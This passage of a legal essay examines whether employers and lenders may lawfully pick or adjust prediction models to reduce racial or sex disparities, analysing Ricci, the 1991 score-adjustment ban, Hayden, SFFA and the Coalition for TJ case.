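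The last alternative was an assessment center. Christopher Hornick, a psychologist who spoke to the board by telephone, believed it would have produced a smaller disparity. But he had not studied the exams in detail, he competed with the company that wrote them, and he suggested that the city use the exam results. Ricci told the board that setting up an assessment center would take several years.

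Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, pointed out that these methods were common. In a 1996 survey, nearly two-thirds of cities used assessment centers to promote fire officers, and those that used written exams typically weighted them at 30%, half as much as New Haven did. She would have asked only whether the city had good cause to doubt that its exams could pass the business necessity test.

She was right that other cities had workable methods, but nobody had measured how well any of them would work in New Haven. Most plaintiffs who reached the third step have lost because they lacked the same kind of evidence.

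### When the employer has to prove the plaintiff's case

At the board's last meeting, its chairman said he understood that whoever wanted to throw out the exam had to show that a better one existed. The city's lawyer replied that Hornick had said there was a better one, and that the employer had to justify its exam. Both would have been describing part of the law if Black firefighters had sued over the results. The city would have had to justify the exam at the second step, and the firefighters would then have had to show a better alternative at the third. Once the city discarded the results, it needed strong evidence of its own that the exam was unjustified or that a better one existed.

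Under *Ricci*, therefore, an employer that discards test results because of race has to show what a plaintiff would normally try to prove, that the test was unjustified or that a better alternative existed. The Court required evidence of more than a disparity, but not proof of a violation. Ginsburg found it hard to see the difference between strong evidence and proof.

In *United States v. Brennan* (2011), white male workers sued after New York City's school board settled a discrimination suit by giving extra seniority to minority and female custodial workers. The Second Circuit held that an employer must have strong evidence of disparate impact liability when it acts, judged by the strength of the evidence rather than by how much the employer fears a lawsuit.

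A stricter standard for alternatives therefore also restricts employers that want to change their tests. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 standard, a plaintiff loses if there is a reasonable dispute about an alternative's cost or effectiveness. The same dispute would leave an employer without strong evidence that it faced liability, so keeping a test would be safer than discarding its results.

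A search for alternative models could produce the evidence New Haven lacked. King and Wang argue that artificial intelligence can supply the strong basis in evidence that an employer needs. A developer can measure two models' performance and disparity on the same records instead of relying on an expert's impression. But whether that evidence is strong enough still depends on the performance tolerance, ε. Upstart's Model 2 was within the monitor's tolerance but outside Upstart's own, so it would be strong evidence only if a court accepted something like the monitor's method.

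The Supreme Court also tried to protect employers that keep their test results. It said that if New Haven used the scores and minority firefighters sued, the city could defend itself by pointing to the liability it would have faced for discarding the scores. That protection is limited, and in *Briscoe v. City of New Haven* (2011) the Second Circuit let a Black firefighter's challenge to the 60/40 weighting go ahead.

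### The ban on adjusting test scores

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 added 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(l), under which employers may not change scores on employment tests, set different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results" because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

The main target was race norming, which ranks people only against members of their own group. Suppose a score of 70 is higher than the scores of 60% of white test-takers and 75% of Black test-takers. Race norming would rank a Black applicant who scored 70 ahead of a white applicant with the same score.

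King and Wang describe a later example, *Biondo v. City of Chicago* (2004). The city feared a disparate impact suit, so it kept separate promotion lists for Black and white firefighters. The Seventh Circuit held that the 1991 Act forbids this, and added that the ban applies even if the adjustment makes a test more accurate. If Black applicants who score 65 do as well on the job as white applicants who score 70, an employer still can't use those scores as separate cutoffs.

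The Fourth Circuit was more flexible about physical tests in *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016). It held that the FBI could require 30 push-ups from male trainees and 14 from female trainees if meeting each number took the same level of fitness.

Title VII doesn't define an employment test, so the ban may not cover some hiring models, such as those that score résumés. The housing and credit statutes have no such clause, but separate cutoffs by race would violate their general bans on disparate treatment.

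### Which model changes carry the most risk

Developers can reduce a disparity in several ways, all of which require data on race or sex. The legal risk depends mainly on whether those data only help the developer build the model or also affect how the model treats a particular applicant. No court has ranked these methods. The order below follows from *Ricci*, the score-adjustment ban and older cases, and it applies to changes an employer makes before using the model.

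| Change | Where data on race or sex enter | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among finished models | The developer compares the models' gaps on past records | Lowest |
| Dropping or adding inputs | The developer checks how each input affects the gap | Low, unless an input stands in for race or sex |
| Penalizing disparity during training | The software uses the groups of people in past records to set the model's weights | Uncertain |
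| Using group membership as an input | The model reads each applicant's race or sex | Very high |
| Setting separate cutoffs | The employer applies a different pass mark to each group | Illegal for employment tests, except perhaps some physical tests |

A developer can train several models without data on race, measure each one's racial disparity on past records and choose one. The chosen model applies the same formula to every applicant. Black and colleagues consider many current techniques for finding less discriminatory models clearly legal, but accept that the legality of some newer ones is uncertain.

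**Dropping or adding inputs.** The closest precedent concerns a police exam in Nassau County, New York. In 1994 the county gave 25,000 applicants an exam with 25 sections. Experts then checked each section for disparities and for its relation to the job, and the county counted only nine sections, according to *Reverse discrimination* (2010), a post on a blog about public employment law. Sixty-eight applicants sued in 1997, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hayden v. County of Nassau*. The trial judge found that the county had designed the exam with race in mind but had given and scored it in a race-neutral way, according to Judge Keith's opinion for the Second Circuit. In 1999 the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit, because intending to reduce a disparity is not the same as intending to discriminate against everyone else.

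The Justice Department's view then was very different from its view now. Gottfredson, a critic of the exam, reports that soon after a court approved it in 1995, the department began encouraging other police forces to consider versions of it.

Leaving out 16 sections of an exam is much like dropping 16 inputs from a model. But *Hayden* is now a weaker precedent, because the trial judge in *Ricci* relied on it and the Supreme Court rejected her conclusion that trying to avoid a disparate impact does not count as discriminatory intent. The Court did not overrule *Hayden*, and an important difference from *Ricci* is that Nassau County chose the sections before it had given anyone a final score.

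Adding an input can be riskier. King and Wang note that attendance at a historically Black college may give a model much the same information as data on race would. An employer that gave extra points for attending such a college to raise Black applicants' scores would be using race by proxy. Rent payments are easier to defend as an input to a credit model because they have an obvious connection to repayment.

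**Penalizing disparity during training.** Here the software looks for the weights that minimize

prediction error + λ × gap between the groups,

where λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap. The software needs to know the group of each person in the training records, but the finished model doesn't ask for an applicant's group. Upstart's own search method is of this general kind.

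This arguably automates the choice among finished models, since the software rejects formulas with large gaps, as a person would. King and Wang also think such a constraint is legal, because it is not a quota. A challenger would reply that race influenced every weight. The software may also learn to reward traits that stand in for group membership. A model constrained to select more women might give points for a career break, which would hurt men and women who never took one.

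**Using group membership as an input** can make a model more accurate if, for example, the same work history predicts performance differently for men and women. But two applicants with identical records could then get different scores because of their sex, which is disparate treatment on its face. The best defense is *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), in which the Supreme Court let an employer consider sex as one factor under an affirmative action plan. The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later decisions may have undermined *Johnson*.

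The Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids setting separate cutoff scores by race. With separate cutoffs, an applicant who scored 67 could pass or fail depending only on race.

### Before and after the model has scored people

In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court said that Title VII lets an employer consider, before using a test or practice, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. The Court also seemed to approve of the consulting company's decision to include extra minority firefighters in its research for the test. After the test, an employer that rejects the results because of race needs a strong basis in evidence for believing that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact.

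A developer who compares models on old records is still at the design stage. But an employer that runs its model on current applicants, sees a large disparity and switches to another model before making any offers is in New Haven's position, because it can identify the people who would have been offered jobs under the first model and lost them because of the switch. If it had found the same disparity in last year's applicants and changed the model before this year's applied, no applicant would have lost a result.

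The Second Circuit treated a change between rounds as lawful in *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013). A white captain had ranked first on one promotion exam, but the city switched to the results of a newer exam before promoting anyone from the earlier list. The court distinguished a general overhaul of the promotion process from rejecting particular scores because of race. Hornick had similarly advised New Haven to use the current results and change the next exam.

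Online hiring often has no separate rounds, so it is harder to tell a design choice from discarding results. An employer that changes its model and applies it only to people who apply afterward is probably making a design choice. If it also rescores everyone still waiting for an answer, it may be discarding results.

Black and colleagues emphasize that New Haven's candidates had studied for months, whereas no applicant can reasonably expect an employer to use a particular model. This makes the *Ricci* candidates more sympathetic than the rejected applicants in most cases about software. But the Court first found that the city had acted because of race, and that finding did not depend on how hard anyone had studied. If an employer replaces a model after scoring applicants, the fact that they did not prepare for it may not make the change legal.

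### Whether a neutral change can be intentional discrimination

People disagree most sharply about changes at the design stage. Black and colleagues argue that a developer who chooses among neutral models isn't making a decision about any individual based on race. They also think no applicant can complain of losing a place because the developer chose a worse model, since several models are equally good and none is the correct one. They compare the choice to deciding where to build a school, which officials may do with racial integration in mind.

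The Office of Legal Counsel says that even neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance, and that the victims are members of the group that is "balanced down." On this view, motive matters more than technique, so choosing among finished models to improve the racial balance could be as illegal as using race as an input.

In the earlier lending example, if the lender replaces model A with the equally profitable model C, 20 fewer people in the first group get loans, 15 of whom would have repaid. Black and colleagues would say that none of the 15 had a right to model A, while the Office would say that the lender turned them away to improve the racial balance. The Office's objection is weaker if the new model approves everyone the old one did plus more people from the second group, but an employer with a fixed number of jobs rarely has that option.

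In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court defined discriminatory purpose as adopting a policy "because of," not merely "in spite of," its harmful effects on a group. A lender could say that it chose C because A excluded people unnecessarily, and that it accepted the effect on the first group as incidental. That is plausible if the lender was looking for any equally profitable model with a smaller gap, but would be much less so if it had first decided how many borrowers of each race it wanted. Black and colleagues agree that racial quotas are illegal.

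The best objection to the Office's opinion comes from Title VII itself. At the third step of a disparate impact case, which the Office accepts exists, an employer can be liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative. An employer that adopts the alternative to avoid liability does so because the alternative reduces a racial disparity, and the Office does not explain why this would not be intentional discrimination under its own rule. The Office could distinguish removing an unnecessary barrier from pursuing a racial balance, but that distinction would also protect most searches for less discriminatory models.

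In a separate opinion in *Ricci*, Justice Scalia wrote that an employer that designs its hiring process to reach the same numbers as a quota is still discriminating, "just one step up the chain." If Title VII requires employers to do this, he reasoned, the statute itself may be unconstitutional. The majority left that question open.

This constitutional argument is strongest for race, because courts apply a less demanding test to laws that treat the sexes differently and no special scrutiny to laws that classify by age or disability. Title VII's ban on disparate treatment, however, covers both race and sex.

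Title VII protects an employer that relies in good faith on the EEOC's written interpretation, even if a court later rejects that interpretation. The EEOC's guidelines on affirmative action allow reasonable steps to correct an actual or potential disparate impact. The Office called those guidelines unlawful in June 2026, so relying on them for new changes is risky.

### Rulings since 2023

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (SFFA, 2023), the Supreme Court struck down admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that considered individual applicants' race, which decided the outcome for some of them. SFFA therefore weighs heavily against using race as a model input. It has less bearing on choosing among models that apply the same formula to every applicant. The Court was also interpreting the Constitution and Title VI, not Title VII, although Justice Gorsuch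 noted in a separate opinion that Title VI and Title VII use similar language.

Black and colleagues cite the law professor Sonja Starr, who distinguishes a neutral method from a neutral goal. In her view, SFFA requires neutral methods but does not stop a government from noticing a disparity and using such methods to reduce it. The Office instead concludes from SFFA that a government may not do indirectly what it cannot do directly.

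*Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (4th Cir. 2023) is closer to a choice between models. A selective public high school in Virginia dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the top students at each middle school. Application readers did not know anyone's race. Asian American students' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. The Fourth Circuit upheld the policy, 2 to 1. It found no intent to discriminate against Asian American students. It also found no disparate impact on them, because they made up about 49% of applicants and received 54% of offers.

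The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented, objecting that the Fourth Circuit's reasoning would permit intentional discrimination against any group that still did well compared with others. The Office of Legal Counsel cites only this dissent, which is not binding law. The First Circuit upheld a similar change at Boston's selective schools in December 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear that case too.

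The choice of comparison would also matter for a model. Suppose a lender moves from model A to model C, and the first group's approval rate falls from 60% to 40%, the same as the second group's. The Fourth Circuit's approach favors the lender because it compares the two groups, whose rates are equal. Alito's favors the rejected applicants because it compares the first group's rate with what it was before the change.

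More recent decisions have helped challengers. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group don't have to meet a higher standard to prove disparate treatment under Title VII. In *Massey v. Borough of Bergenfield* (2026), the Third Circuit held that a preference for diversity is not a legitimate reason for an employment decision. Neither case involved a neutral selection method, so neither settles whether an employer may choose such a method because it produces a smaller disparity.

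For now, choosing a less discriminatory model before using it is probably legal. *Ricci* does not forbid it, Title VII's third step depends on employers being able to adopt alternatives, and the two appeals courts that considered similar changes in school admissions allowed them. The main risk is that the Supreme Court will adopt the Justice Department's view, which already guides federal enforcement.

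### Questions no court has decided

No court appears to have decided whether an employer discriminates by choosing a prediction model because it produces a smaller disparity. The law is also unsettled on whether penalizing disparity during training counts as altering test results under the 1991 Act, even though the finished model applies the same formula to everyone.

Courts have not decided when *Ricci* protects the results of a model that screens applicants continuously. They also have not decided whether finding a less discriminatory model gives an employer a strong basis in evidence for replacing the old one, or how much worse the new model can perform and still provide that basis.

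The constitutional question that Scalia raised is also still open. If courts held that the government may not push employers to reduce racial disparities, even by neutral means, they could strike down part of Title VII and a state law requiring a search for less discriminatory models. An employer could still search voluntarily, unless courts also decided that choosing a model for its racial effects is disparate treatment.
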